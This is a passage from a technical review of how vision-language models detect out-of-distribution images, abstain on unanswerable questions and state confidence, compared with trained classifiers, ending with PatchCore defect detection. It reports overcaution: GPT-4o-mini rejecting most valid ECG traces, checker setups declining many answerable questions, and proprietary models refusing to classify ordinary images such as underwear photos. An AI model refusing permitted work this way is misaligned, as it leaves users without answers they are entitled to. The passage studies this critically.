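The second test uses pictures of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Wang and Nalisnick asked the models to label each trace "normal" or "abnormal" and gave them 500 of each, along with 500 pictures of random lines. Each random line joins 128 random points and usually doubles back on itself. An ECG trace never does this because it is plotted against time, so the two should be easy to tell apart.

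| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Valid traces rejected, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.698 | 0.308 | 0.426 | 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.598 | 1.000 | 0.749 | 336 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.907 | 0.972 | 0.939 | 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.398 | 1.000 | 0.570 | 756 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.360 | 1.000 | 0.529 | 889 |

GPT-4o-mini's recall of 1.000 means that it rejected all 500 random lines. With a precision of 0.360, those 500 were only 36% of its rejections, so it rejected about 500/0.360 = 1,389 pictures in total, including 889 of the 1,000 valid traces. A program that rejected every picture without looking would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 500/1,500, or one third. Its F1 would be

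F1 = 2 · (1/3) · 1 / (1/3 + 1) = 0.50,

hardly worse than GPT-4o-mini's 0.529.

Larger models did not do better. Qwen 2.5 72B rejected about 15 times as many valid traces as Qwen 2.5 7B. Precision and recall were remarkable for the two 7B models but not for the 3B and 72B models, although Wang and Nalisnick describe the Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5 models as a group that way.

The prompt may be responsible for many of these rejections. The model was instructed to answer "unknown" if the picture didn't look like an ECG or if it couldn't classify the picture as normal or abnormal. GPT-4o-mini may have recognised most of the traces as ECGs but been unable to tell whether they were normal. "Unknown" would then have followed the instructions, but the scoring still counts it as a false alarm. Qwen 2 7B accepted 999 valid traces, but precision and recall don't measure how many it labelled correctly, and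 it could have been guessing. Asking first whether the picture shows an ECG, and only then whether the trace is normal, would test the two abilities separately.

### Corrupted photographs and galaxies

Wang and Nalisnick also tested images that belong to a listed class but are hard to recognise. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs that fit CIFAR-10 classes and corrupted them with increasing strengths of Gaussian noise, blur, pixelation or PixMix, which blends in other patterns. When the prompt only asked for a class, accuracy fell sharply as the corruption increased. When the prompt also allowed the answer "unknown", the models rejected more images as the corruption increased, and their accuracy on the images they still classified was much higher, often nearly perfect.

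These results need to be read alongside the rejection rate, because a model can also be perfectly accurate by answering only the ten easiest photographs. They still show that the models tended to reject the photographs they would have mislabelled. A trained classifier with a threshold on its softmax output can do this too, and a fair comparison would measure accuracy when both methods answer the same share of images.

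Letting the models answer "unknown" barely helped on Galaxy Zoo, a collection of galaxy images that volunteers have sorted by shape. Wang and Nalisnick selected 5,000 images and asked the models to classify each as smooth and round, smooth and cigar-shaped, a disk seen edge-on, or a spiral without a bar. They grouped the images by whether more than 75%, 50% to 75%, or less than 50% of the volunteers had chosen the most popular category. Accuracy fell as the volunteers' agreement fell, and the models' use of "unknown" didn't prevent this.

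Wang and Nalisnick suspect that the models lack the knowledge of galaxies needed to recognise ambiguous ones. Someone who doesn't know what a faint spiral arm looks like will see a smooth galaxy and have no reason to hesitate. Wang and Nalisnick cite earlier work in which ordinary CLIP classified galaxies significantly worse than a version fine-tuned for the task. But they didn't test rejection with a specialised model, so this remains a hypothesis. Even a model with expert knowledge would have been somewhat less accurate on the hardest group, since fewer than half of the volunteers chose the label counted as correct.

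A lack of domain knowledge doesn't predict which way a model will fail. On ECGs, GPT-4o-mini rejected nearly everything, while on galaxies the models accepted images that they misclassified. The prompts may explain part of the difference, because the galaxy prompt begins by telling the model it is an expert astronomer. A user in a specialised field should therefore measure both kinds of error on labelled examples before relying on a model's "unknown" answers.

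### Uncertainty from repeated answers

A reply of "unknown" gives no indication of how close the decision was. To get a graded score without access to the model's internal numbers, Wang and Nalisnick ask for a short description of the same image several times, with some randomness in the choice of words. A separate language model turns each description into a vector e. With n descriptions, caption diversity is one minus the average cosine similarity of all pairs:

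D = 1 − [2 / (n(n − 1))] · Σ_(i<j) cos(e_i, e_j).

Suppose three captions of a clear photograph all describe a cat on a sofa, and their pairwise similarities are 0.95, 0.94 and 0.90. The average is 0.93 and the diversity is 0.07. Under heavy noise, the captions might be "a cat on a sofa", "a dog in the snow" and "a pattern of coloured dots", with similarities of 0.50, 0.15 and 0.25. The average is then 0.30 and the diversity is 0.70.

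Wang and Nalisnick used 20 captions per image. Caption diversity rose with corruption strength for all the models, and the images a model rejected had more diverse captions than those it classified. Measuring diversity requires no labels, so a user can check in advance whether a model's uncertainty responds to image quality. For the galaxies, diversity stayed flat as the volunteers' disagreement increased. If a model describes a galaxy as "a smooth, bright elliptical shape" every time, diversity is low even if half the volunteers saw spiral arms. The spread of repeated classifications was equally uninformative.

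Caption diversity measures how unclear a picture is to the model, so it can miss a clear picture whose subject is not on the user's list. A sharp photograph of a centipede should produce 20 captions that mention a centipede, so diversity would be low even though the sorter ought to reject the image. The method therefore suits the noisy image of a cat but not semantic shift.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy for language models in 2023. The method groups repeated answers to the question itself by meaning, then computes the entropy as for an ensemble, using each group's share of the answers in place of a class probability. If seven of ten answers are "cat", two are "dog" and one is "fox", the entropy is 0.80 with natural logarithms, compared with 2.30 if all ten differed.

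*Uncertainty-o* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also changes the input before each answer, by rephrasing the question and rotating, blurring or brightening the picture. A model that really recognises a cat should still recognise it after a slight rotation. The method then groups the answers by meaning and divides their entropy by the largest possible value, which gives 0.35 for the ten answers above.

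Zhang and colleagues tested whether wrong answers get higher uncertainty than right ones, which is failure detection, not OOD detection. For GPT-4o on MM-Vet, a set of questions about images, their method's AUROC was 56.1%, compared with 52.8% for semantic entropy. On chest X-rays, it was 59.0% against 52.4%. The improvement is consistent, but these values are not far above chance. They also interpret the variation caused by changing the input as aleatoric uncertainty and the entropy of the answers as epistemic uncertainty. Both come from the same set of answers, so the method can't separate them. Blurring an image also removes information, so a changed answer may be reasonable.

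All these methods miss errors that the model repeats. If it must choose among the ten classes and answers "frog" every time it sees the centipede, the entropy is zero. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) found such a weakness on 553 science questions with images, nearly half of which they had altered to make them unanswerable. They sampled ten answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and counted the model as declining if no answer had a majority. It declined only 17% of the unanswerable questions, and its accuracy on the answerable ones was 49%, compared with 61% when it never declined.

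### Multiple-choice questions without a right answer

Removing the correct option from a multiple-choice question is much like showing a classifier an image that belongs to none of its classes. In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) made 820 such questions from MMBench, a general test of image understanding. They made another 919 unsolvable questions by replacing all the options with those of an unrelated question, and 356 by replacing the picture.

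Their main measure is dual accuracy. A model gets credit only if it answers the original question correctly and declines the altered version, so a model that always answers or always declines scores zero. It must do both with the options in every rotated order. *Dr. No* (2026), a paper on making models abstain by adjusting their internal features, uses the same measure.

The table gives results in per cent for questions with the correct option removed. The first column shows accuracy on the original questions with MMBench's usual prompt, and the others show dual accuracy.

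| Model | Original questions | No mention of declining | "None of the above" as an option | Instruction to decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 45.6 | 57.8 | 59.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.0 | 33.5 | 48.9 | 45.1 |
| InternVL2-40B | 91.1 | 43.5 | 55.9 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.7 | 32.2 | 49.0 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 84.3 | 50.5 | 29.9 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 86.0 | 4.5 | 29.4 | 25.9 |

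A model's accuracy on the original questions is a poor guide to how well it declines to answer. LLaVA-OneVision-7B beats GPT-4o on the original questions but almost never declines unless told that it may. Adding an option or instruction to decline usually helps, but the option made LLaVA-NeXT-34B much worse, so users can't assume that a prompt that works for one model will work for another.

GPT-4o-mini's dual accuracy of 48.9% is compatible with its recall of 97.4% in Wang and Nalisnick's test. Dual accuracy requires two correct responses and consistency across the rotated options, and many of the questions involve counting, locating or comparing objects, which is harder than naming an object such as a centipede.

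Miyai and colleagues also examined why models fail to decline. They put the correct answer into the prompt but left it out of the options. For example, the prompt said there were three cows, and the options were "two", "four", "eight" and "none of the above". GPT-4o mostly chose "none of the above", which suggests that its remaining errors come from misreading the picture. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL often failed even when given the answer, so better vision alone wouldn't fix their failures.

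Asking GPT-4o to review its own answer raised its accuracy on these altered questions from 52.3% to 75.1%. But its accuracy on the original questions fell from 80.2% to 69.8%, because it also declined some that it could have answered. Dual accuracy still rose by almost ten points. GPT-4o already declined 90% of the questions with the wrong picture, and on these the review lowered dual accuracy from 65.2% to 57.9%.

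A model can score well on part of the benchmark without looking at the image, a flaw that may help models to decline. He and Chen trained a small network on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's features for the text alone to predict whether a question was answerable. On this benchmark, it was right 90% of the time. That is unsurprising where the options come from another question, since "red" and "blue" clearly don't answer a question about the number of cows.

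### Abstention and over-rejection in newer models

Recent models still rarely decline to answer unless the prompt encourages it. Madhusudhan and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded, and an open Qwen model. They compared a standard prompt, which leaves the model free to decline, with one that urges it to decline and describes the consequences of a wrong answer. The table shows their results on the science questions, in per cent.

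| Model | Answerable, correct: standard | Unanswerable, declined: standard | Answerable, correct: urged | Unanswerable, declined: urged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7 | 1.2 | 59.7 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5 | 68.3 | 4.9 | 61.8 | 37.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | 50.0 | 4.0 | 47.3 | 18.2 |

The stronger prompt made the models decline much more often and lowered accuracy only slightly, but they still answered most of the unanswerable questions. Under the standard prompt, general step-by-step reasoning hardly changed how often they declined. Asking Claude to reason specifically about whether the evidence was available did help, and it then declined 62.8% of the unanswerable questions and answered 64.3% of the others correctly.

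Madhusudhan and colleagues say their results agree with an earlier text-only study by Kirichenko and colleagues, in which training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. But Madhusudhan and colleagues varied the prompt, not the training, so their results are weak evidence for that effect. A proper test would compare the same model before and after such training.

With the stronger prompt and step-by-step reasoning, Claude declined 78.5% of questions rewritten to ask for something impossible, but only 26.2% of those where part of the picture was masked or cropped away. By analogy, a centipede that clearly matches none of ten names should be easier to reject than a photograph missing the detail needed to classify it.

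Adding a second model to check the answers made the system reject too many questions. When one copy of Claude answered and another could override it, the pair declined 82.9% of the unanswerable questions, even with the standard prompt. But it correctly answered only 38.2% of the answerable ones, compared with 60.7% for a single copy.

He and Chen found the same trade-off with 300 test questions about unedited photographs, chosen so that the text alone wouldn't reveal which were answerable. When asked the questions directly, eight open models declined 11.4% of the unanswerable ones on average, and three closed models declined 16.3%. When asked whether the photograph contained enough information, the open models correctly said no for 78.0% of the unanswerable questions, and the closed models for 94.9%. But the open models also rejected 22.8% of the answerable questions, and the closed models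 31.6%. In a manual check of 100 test questions, 93% had correct annotations, so labelling errors probably explain only a small part of these results.

Training can reduce both errors at once. He and Chen fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to state whether it would answer or decline, then give reasons consistent with that choice. The share of correct decisions on their test rose from 59% to 89%. However, the training and test questions came from the same source. On TUBench, a benchmark built by other researchers, a 3B model trained this way averaged an F1 of 53.3%, only 1.1 points above GPT-4o.

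## Comparing generative models' confidence scores with earlier detectors

Kim and colleagues asked generative models for a confidence score for every class, to get graded scores instead of just a label or "unknown". They used OpenOOD's ImageNet-200 benchmark, for which results from trained classifiers were already available. Their study comes closest to a direct comparison of the two approaches, though all its generative models date from 2024 or earlier.

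### From stated confidence to a detection score

The prompt lists the 200 known classes plus a "none of these classes" option. The model must choose one and give each of the 201 options a confidence between 0 and 100. These numbers don't have to add up to 100, because Kim and colleagues found that the answers improved without that requirement. The prompt also includes formatting rules and two sample answers, one for an image from a known class and one for an image from outside those classes. With only one sample, the models tended to copy it whatever the image showed. On a subset of 4,170 images, the rules and samples reduced InternVL2-76B's formatting failures from 1,280 to 147.

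The model may choose the extra class when no listed class fits or when it is uncertain. A blurred photograph of a known animal can therefore be assigned to the extra class.

The detection score is a softmax over all 201 confidences c, of which only the largest value for a known class counts:

S(x) = max_(i known) exp(c_i) / Σ_j exp(c_j).

One of the published examples is an image of a centipede, a known class in ImageNet-200. GPT-4o gave 40 to "centipede", 45 to "snail" and 80 to "none of these classes", so it wrongly rejected the image. If the softmax is applied to these numbers without rescaling, the resulting score is about exp(45 − 80), or 6 × 10⁻¹⁶.

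The softmax is a poor choice for numbers on this scale. Suppose a model gives "bee" 98 and the extra class 1 for one photograph, but 60 and 20 for another. The second answer is clearly less confident, yet the softmax scores for both are so close to one that 64-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly one. The same happens whenever a known class leads by more than about 37 points. Subtracting the confidence in the extra class from the highest confidence in a known class would preserve the difference. Kim and colleagues compared three scoring formulas in a later experiment and found hardly any difference, but all three start with a softmax.

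### Results on ImageNet-200

The table gives results in per cent, averaged over the two near-OOD sets and the three far-OOD sets. SCALE and ASH are the activation-reshaping methods described earlier. The ASH results are for a network trained with AugMix. The study lists only AUROC for SCALE.

| Model or method | Valid answers | Near AUROC | Near FPR95 | Far AUROC | Far FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
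| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 86.7 | 30.6 | 96.9 | 4.4 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 91.9 | 83.2 | 38.4 | 96.6 | 4.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.4 | 65.1 | 65.7 | 93.0 | 12.6 |
| InternVL2-76B | 97.4 | 67.3 | 100 | 92.4 | 100 |
| OpenCLIP | 100 | 81.8 | 66.9 | 90.9 | 46.0 |
| SCALE | – | 84.8 | – | 94.0 | – |
| ASH with AugMix | – | 82.9 | 63.5 | 94.7 | 23.7 |

GPT-4o has the highest near-OOD AUROC, but it leads SCALE by only two points. Most of its lead over ASH comes from NINCO, where it scores 92.1% against 85.7%. On SSB-hard, the scores are 81.4% and 80.0%. The generative models were tested on only a quarter of the benchmark (23,031 images), while the classifier results cover all of it. The sampling error is roughly one point either way, which could explain the lead on SSB-hard but is too small to explain the one on NINCO.

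GPT-4o's lead looks much larger on FPR95, at 30.6% against 63.5% for ASH. But the ASH figure comes from OpenOOD's leaderboard, which seems to use the opposite convention, measuring how many known images are wrongly flagged when 95% of the foreign ones are caught. GPT-4o could do badly on that measure. On a smaller sample, it assigned 16% of the foreign images to a known class, and its scores are mostly close to 0 or 100, so to catch 95% of the foreign images it would have to flag many known images with the same high scores. OpenCLIP is a safer reference because Kim and colleagues scored it themselves, and its near-OOD FPR95 is more than twice GPT-4o's.

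Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a far lower near-OOD AUROC than both classifier methods, but its near-OOD FPR95 is close to that of ASH. Nearly all its confidence scores seem to take one of two values. If it accepted 95% of known images and 65.7% of near-OOD images at its only useful threshold, its AUROC, with straight lines joining the points of the ROC curve, would be ½ · (1 + 0.95 − 0.657), or 64.7%. This is almost exactly the published average. A detector with the same two acceptance rates but finely graded, normally distributed scores would have an AUROC of about 81%, so Claude's low AUROC mostly reflects its lack of finer-grained scores. A user who wanted to accept 95% of known images would probably notice little difference between Claude and ASH, apart from Claude's missing answers.

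An FPR95 of 100% can mean little, as InternVL2-76B's results show. When Kim and colleagues pooled all the foreign images, the model's FPR95 was 100% on the main sample, 50% on the images that every tested model but one answered validly, and 44% on the smaller sample. Its AUROC stayed between 73% and 75%. Tied scores cause such jumps in FPR95, as described earlier.

Tied confidence scores matter less to a user who mainly wants correct labels, but the quality of the confidence still matters. InternVL2-76B labelled 88.3% of the known images correctly, close to GPT-4o's 89.8%. But it gave high confidence to many of its wrong labels, so its AURC (the average risk as the confidence threshold moves, multiplied by 1,000) was 75, compared with 19 for GPT-4o.

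### Answers that don't count

All of these figures exclude invalid answers. GPT-4o gave 3,342 invalid answers, nearly all of them statements that it couldn't identify the image or help with the request. Content rules caused some of the refusals. For example, all three proprietary models declined to classify pictures from SSB-hard that showed underwear or a submachine gun, but the open models classified them.

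The handling of invalid answers can change the error rate considerably. Suppose GPT-4o receives 1,000 images from NINCO and gives no valid answer for 145 of them. It accepts 22.3% of the other 855, or 191. If the system rejects every image without a valid answer, the error rate is 191 / 1,000, or 19%. If it accepts those images, the error rate is (191 + 145) / 1,000, or 34%.

The lower figure comes with more rejected known images, because these also produce invalid answers. Kim and colleagues report that failures are spread evenly across the datasets, so GPT-4o would also give valid answers for about 855 of 1,000 known images. A threshold that accepts 95% of those 855 accepts 812, or 81% of all the known images. For a fair comparison, ASH should also accept 81%. If its scores follow two normal distributions of equal width, which fits its published results on NINCO well, it would then accept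 about 27% of the foreign images, and GPT-4o's advantage on NINCO would shrink from 34 percentage points to about 8.

Leaving out invalid answers could also make the remaining images easier on average, but this effect seems small. OpenCLIP's AUROC for all foreign images was 84.3% on the images that GPT-4o answered and 83.5% on the full sample. GPT-4o reached 88.5%.

The exclusions may hide some of Claude's successes. Claude named a class that wasn't on the list in 1,940 cases, and about nine tenths of the test images were foreign. A user who gets the correct name for a foreign object learns that the object isn't on the list. Such an answer breaks the format, but a program could count it as a rejection after checking that the name isn't a synonym of a known class.

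GPT-4o had more trouble with small images. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, it gave valid answers for only 66.4% of the images. On those, it separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 96.6%, compared with 91.6% for OpenCLIP on all the images. GPT-4o's higher score doesn't establish that it is the better detector, because the score leaves out the third of the images without valid answers. InternVL2-26B answered 99.8% of the images, with an AUROC of 87.7%.

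### The order of the class names

The order in which the 200 class names are listed can affect the answers. Kim and colleagues sorted the classes into groups such as birds, vehicles and food, then moved the group containing the correct label to the start or end of the list. Compared with the original order, InternVL2-26B classified and detected better when that group came first, and worse when it came last or when the order was random.

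This test shows that order matters, but not how much it matters in practice, because moving the right group to the front requires knowing the answer. The test also treated known and foreign images differently, because foreign images have no right group and so always got a random order. It covered only one model. Someone comparing models could use the same set of random orders for known and foreign images and report how much the results vary.

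### Reflexive Guidance

Models often avoid naming anything outside the list, even if they recognise the object. Reflexive Guidance, the prompting method that Kim and colleagues propose, therefore lets the model add names of its own. It has two stages:

1. The model sees the image and suggests 20 classes that look similar to it and 20 that don't. The prompt forbids the names of known classes. A program then removes duplicates and any suggestion that exactly matches a known name.
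2. The model sees the image again with the usual prompt, but the list now contains the suggested names as well as the known classes and "none of these classes". The detection score is still the highest softmax value among the known classes.

The suggestions can help. The model labelled a photograph of a doughnut "bagel", a known class, without them and "chocolate dipped donut" with them. NegLabel applies the same idea to CLIP, but uses the same extra names for every image.

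The next table shows the results before and after the change, in per cent. FPR90 is like FPR95, except that the threshold accepts at least 90% of known images.

| Model | Valid answers | AUROC | FPR95 | FPR90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.6 → 79.6 | 89.9 → 94.6 | 19.3 → 25.7 | 15.6 → 4.0 |
| InternVL2-76B | 97.3 → 95.8 | 75.3 → 90.6 | 44.5 → 64.4 | 44.5 → 8.9 |
| InternVL2-26B | 61.0 → 86.1 | 63.1 → 93.2 | 73.1 → 10.3 | 73.1 → 10.2 |

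InternVL2-26B improved on every measure, but its AUROC rose only to 65.9% when GPT-4o suggested 40 names from the list of known classes without seeing the image. GPT-4o's own gains were nearly all on near-OOD images. Its AUROC rose from 82.3% to 92.6% on SSB-hard but fell by a point on iNaturalist.

At the 95% threshold, the two larger models got worse. Kim and colleagues attribute this to known images with doubtful labels. One image labelled "grand piano" shows only the mechanism inside, and GPT-4o suggested the label "grand piano mechanism" and chose it. In another, labelled "bee", a plant fills most of the picture. A capable model rejects such images with high confidence, so the threshold must be very low to accept 95% of known images. The large improvement at 90% fits this explanation.

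But it would also fit any other fault that affects between 5% and 10% of known images, and some of the published examples look like faults of the method. GPT-4o rejected an image labelled "canoe" in favour of its own suggestion, "kayaking gear". For a wheelbarrow, it gave "wheelbarrow" and "wheel" 90 each, which halves the score even though the right label is among the top two. Removing exact matches doesn't stop the model from suggesting a part, a subtype or an accessory of a known class. Kim and colleagues say that the higher FPR95 isn't a negative effect of the method. That seems too generous, because a user who wants canoes accepted still loses some of them.

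The sample is also small, with 400 known images. GPT-4o gave valid answers for perhaps 320 of them with Reflexive Guidance, so about 16 images determine the 95% threshold. The reported gain in GPT-4o's classification accuracy, from 90.6% to 91.6%, is also uncertain, because its accuracy fell from 93.9% to 92.2% on the images for which all three models gave valid answers with both prompts.

Invalid answers make the result for GPT-4o even worse. Depending on how they are counted, its error on foreign images at the 95% threshold was between 17% and 29% without Reflexive Guidance and between 20% and 41% with it. Reflexive Guidance is therefore worth trying for a model that rarely rejects anything, or for a user who can tolerate losing a tenth of the known images. It is a doubtful choice for a strong model that must accept nearly all known images.

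### Letting CLIP do the scoring

Other researchers use generative models only to suggest class names and score the images with CLIP. This avoids badly formatted confidence scores and needs far fewer calls to the larger model. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, MM-OOD. For near-OOD detection, it picks the most typical image of each known class and prompts a generative model for things that look similar but belong to other categories.

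Showing the model a known image hindered far-OOD detection because the class names it suggested stayed too close to that image. MM-OOD therefore starts with text alone. The model suggests a class unlike the known ones, an image generator draws it, and the model receives the drawing and generates the final name. CLIP then compares each test image with all the known and suggested names. The score is the highest softmax value among the known names minus a quarter of the highest value among the suggested names.

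When one of ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 was the known data and the other the foreign data, MM-OOD averaged an AUROC of 99.0% and an FPR95 of 4.5%, compared with 98.7% and 6.7% for EOE, which gets its names from a text-only language model. The far-OOD results are less convincing. On collections of birds and pets, CLIP's largest raw similarity had a higher average AUROC than MM-OOD in Xu and colleagues' own table, although they claim superior results on both. On the birds, random words from WordNet did almost as well as the generated names, with 98.6% against 98.7%.

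With ImageNet-1K as the known data, MM-OOD's best average AUROC was 83.8%. This is slightly above EOE's in the same study, but seven points below the 90.8% that Hu and colleagues list for plain MCM, which uses no extra names, on the same four out-of-distribution datasets. The implementations may differ, but if that doesn't explain the gap, the extra names may be making detection worse.

*ANTS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead collects test images that NegLabel flags as out-of-distribution and asks a generative model to describe each in fewer than eight words. These descriptions serve as negative labels for far-OOD images. For near-OOD images, the model names lookalikes of only the known classes that CLIP has predicted most often. The method then weights each set of labels by how well it matches the collected images. Zhu and colleagues report that ANTS lowers FPR95 on ImageNet by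 about three points in both settings. Like the adaptive prototypes of Hu and colleagues, it learns from the images it is tested on.

Neither study shows whether a generative model's own confidence is a good detection score, and neither uses trained classifiers as its main comparison.

### Other evidence on stated confidence

The reliability of a model's stated confidence depends strongly on the model and the task. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer questions about images and state how sure they were. The table shows results for MMMU-Pro, which has difficult questions from many academic subjects, and MathVista, which has mathematical questions. Calibration error is in percentage points.

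| Model | Accuracy, MMMU-Pro (%) | Calibration error, MMMU-Pro | Calibration error, MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7 | 4.7 | 24.2 |
| o4-mini | 68.7 | 17.4 | 38.8 |
| o1 | 70.4 | 24.5 | 47.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0 | 32.1 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.8 | 39.2 | 46.6 |

Most of the models were overconfident. The exception was o3, which OpenAI trained to use images in its reasoning, but its calibration error of 24 points on MathVista suggests that it was not well calibrated on every task. Most models were also worse calibrated on problems presented as pictures than on the same problems presented as text. On one set of paired problems, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's calibration error was 43 points for pictures and 20 for text.

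Kim and colleagues measured a calibration error of only 2.4 points for GPT-4o on ImageNet-200. Naming common objects is much easier than answering MMMU-Pro questions, and a model that is nearly always confident and usually right will have a low calibration error. This result doesn't show that its confidence would remain reliable on harder images. To improve that reliability, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, add noise to the part of an image that shows the relevant object and train the model to state less confidence as the noise increases. They report better calibration without a loss of accuracy, but noise imitates an unclear view of a familiar object rather than a clear picture of an out-of-distribution one.

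Instead of a model's stated confidence, one can use the probability it computes for each token, a word or piece of a word, as it writes. Someone who runs an open model can read off the probabilities of "cat" and "none" at the start of the answer. These are much finer than round numbers such as 95 or 100, so they should produce fewer ties. But longer names tend to get lower probabilities. If the three words of "great white shark" have probabilities of 0.8, 0.95 and 0.95, the whole name has a probability of only 0.72. And if the model writes its reasoning first, the label mostly follows from that reasoning, so its probability may be close to one even when the reasoning is wrong. Kim and colleagues used only the written answers, and a literature search found no test of token probabilities on OpenOOD's benchmarks.

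Newer models don't necessarily state their confidence more accurately, though the evidence is indirect. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scores language models' confidence by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and always stating 50% confidence gives 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 and GPT-5 scored 0.117, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than models of the previous generation.

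Abstention remains just as uneven. In one set of results from *TRAPSBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained in 81% of the cases where it should have, but in another set it did so in only 10%. In both sets, it rarely abstained when it should have answered. We found no published test that compares current frontier models with trained classifiers on the same OOD images. GPT-4o's small lead over SCALE may have grown since 2024, but trained classifiers have improved too, as the results for EVA02-L show.

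### Cost per image

Kim and colleagues paid $73 to send 4,170 images to GPT-4o, or 1.8 cents per image. Adding Reflexive Guidance raised this to $107, or 2.6 cents per image. Gemini Pro 1.5 cost 4.6 cents per image and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 5.5 cents. At GPT-4o's rate, the full ImageNet-200 benchmark of 94,908 images would have cost about $1,660. Prices have changed since, but the method still uses many tokens because the model has to write a number for each of the 201 classes. For InternVL2-76B, the prompt takes about 5,350 tokens of text and the answer about 1,940. An answer with only a label would be much cheaper but would give no graded score.

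By the same study's estimate, InternVL2-76B needs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per image. A trained classifier such as ResNet-50 needs roughly four billion multiplications, about a hundred thousand times fewer, and SCALE adds almost no computation to that. On one set of yes-or-no questions in OODBench, Lin and colleagues measured response times of about 3.5 seconds per question with GPT-4o and one second with Gemini.

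The classifier also has to be trained on labelled images, so a generative model may well be cheaper overall for someone with a few hundred photographs to sort. For a camera that takes a million pictures a day, GPT-4o would have cost $18,000 a day at 1.8 cents per image. A cheaper detector could first decide the clear cases and pass only images that score near its threshold to the larger model, but this would still miss out-of-distribution images that the detector accepts with high confidence.

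### A checklist for a fair comparison

Someone who wants to compare a current generative model with earlier detectors could use the following list.

- Give every system the same images and the same known classes. State whether "foreign" means outside the training data or outside the list of names, and have people check the labels of both groups.
- Include strong opponents, such as a heavily pre-trained classifier with Mahalanobis++ and CLIP with NegLabel.
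- Count every image. Decide in advance whether an invalid answer means rejection, apply the same rule to known and foreign images, and report the number of invalid answers for each.
- Choose prompts, thresholds and extra class names on separate images. If a method adapts to the test images, say so and vary the share of foreign ones.
- Compare the systems where they accept the same share of known images. Add AUROC if the scores are graded, and state the direction of FPR95 and how many scores are tied.
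- Use several random orders of the class names, and repeat some of the queries to see how much the answers vary.
- Measure separately how often the systems give known images the right label.
- Report near-OOD and far-OOD sets one by one, with sampling errors. In a pooled ImageNet-200 result, more than half of the foreign images come from SSB-hard.
- Record the exact model version, the date, the full prompt, the cost and the time per image, since a hosted model may change or disappear before anyone can repeat the test.

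## Finding manufacturing defects and unusual events

A classifier that labels a scratched bottle "bottle" with high confidence is right, but the label doesn't help a factory inspector who already knows that the photograph shows a bottle. A small scratch also barely changes features that describe the whole picture. For example, a scratch of 1,000 pixels covers only 0.1% of a one-megapixel photograph.

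Defect detection also draws a different boundary between normal and anomalous images. A list of class names is enough to exclude centipedes, but deciding whether a bottle may have a seam down its side requires a set of defect-free examples or a written specification. The task is closer to finding an abnormal heartbeat in an electrocardiogram than to rejecting pictures that aren't electrocardiograms. Yang and colleagues classify it as sensory anomaly detection because the object's class stays the same while its appearance changes.

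### PatchCore

Factories have plenty of photographs of good items but few of defects, and nobody can list every defect in advance. PatchCore, a widely used specialist baseline, therefore learns only from good items. Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, describe four steps:

1. Run each normal image through a network already trained on ImageNet and take features from its middle layers, where each feature vector describes a small patch. The last layers lose fine detail and are too closely tied to ImageNet's classes.
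2. Average each patch's features with those of its immediate neighbours, so that small shifts in position matter less.
3. Store the results in a memory bank. To shrink the bank, keep adding the patch that lies furthest from those already chosen, and discard the rest.
4. For a new image, measure the distance from each patch to its nearest match in the bank. The largest of these distances is the basis of the image's score.

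In symbols, with P(x) for the patches of image x and M for the bank,

s*(x) = max_(p in P(x)) min_(m in M) ‖p − m‖.

This anomaly score is higher when the image looks more anomalous, whereas the detection scores in earlier sections are lower. It applies the nearest-neighbour idea to patches instead of whole images.

Suppose the bank holds three patches with two features each: a bottle's neck at (0, 0), its body at (4, 0) and its base at (4, 4). The new bottle has a chipped base.

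| Patch of the new bottle | Features | Nearest stored patch | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neck | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Body | (4, 0.5) | (4, 0) | 0.5 |
| Chipped base | (7, 4) | (4, 4) | 3 |

The score is 3. If the base were sound and lay at (4, 4.5), the score would be 1. Averaging the distances instead would hide the defect in a real image, which has many more patches. Adding one distance of 3 to 783 distances of 0.5 raises the average from 0.500 to only 0.503.

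PatchCore then multiplies the score by a weight that depends on how isolated the matching patch m* is in the bank:

w = 1 − exp(‖p − m*‖) / Σ_(m near m*) exp(‖p − m‖).

If the sum covers m* and its closest neighbour, (4, 0), the chipped patch is 3 away from m* and 5 away from the neighbour. The weight is then 0.88 and the final score is 2.64. If the neighbour were only 3.2 away from the chipped patch, the weight would be 0.55 and the score 1.65. The chipped patch therefore gets a higher score when its best match is itself rare among good bottles.

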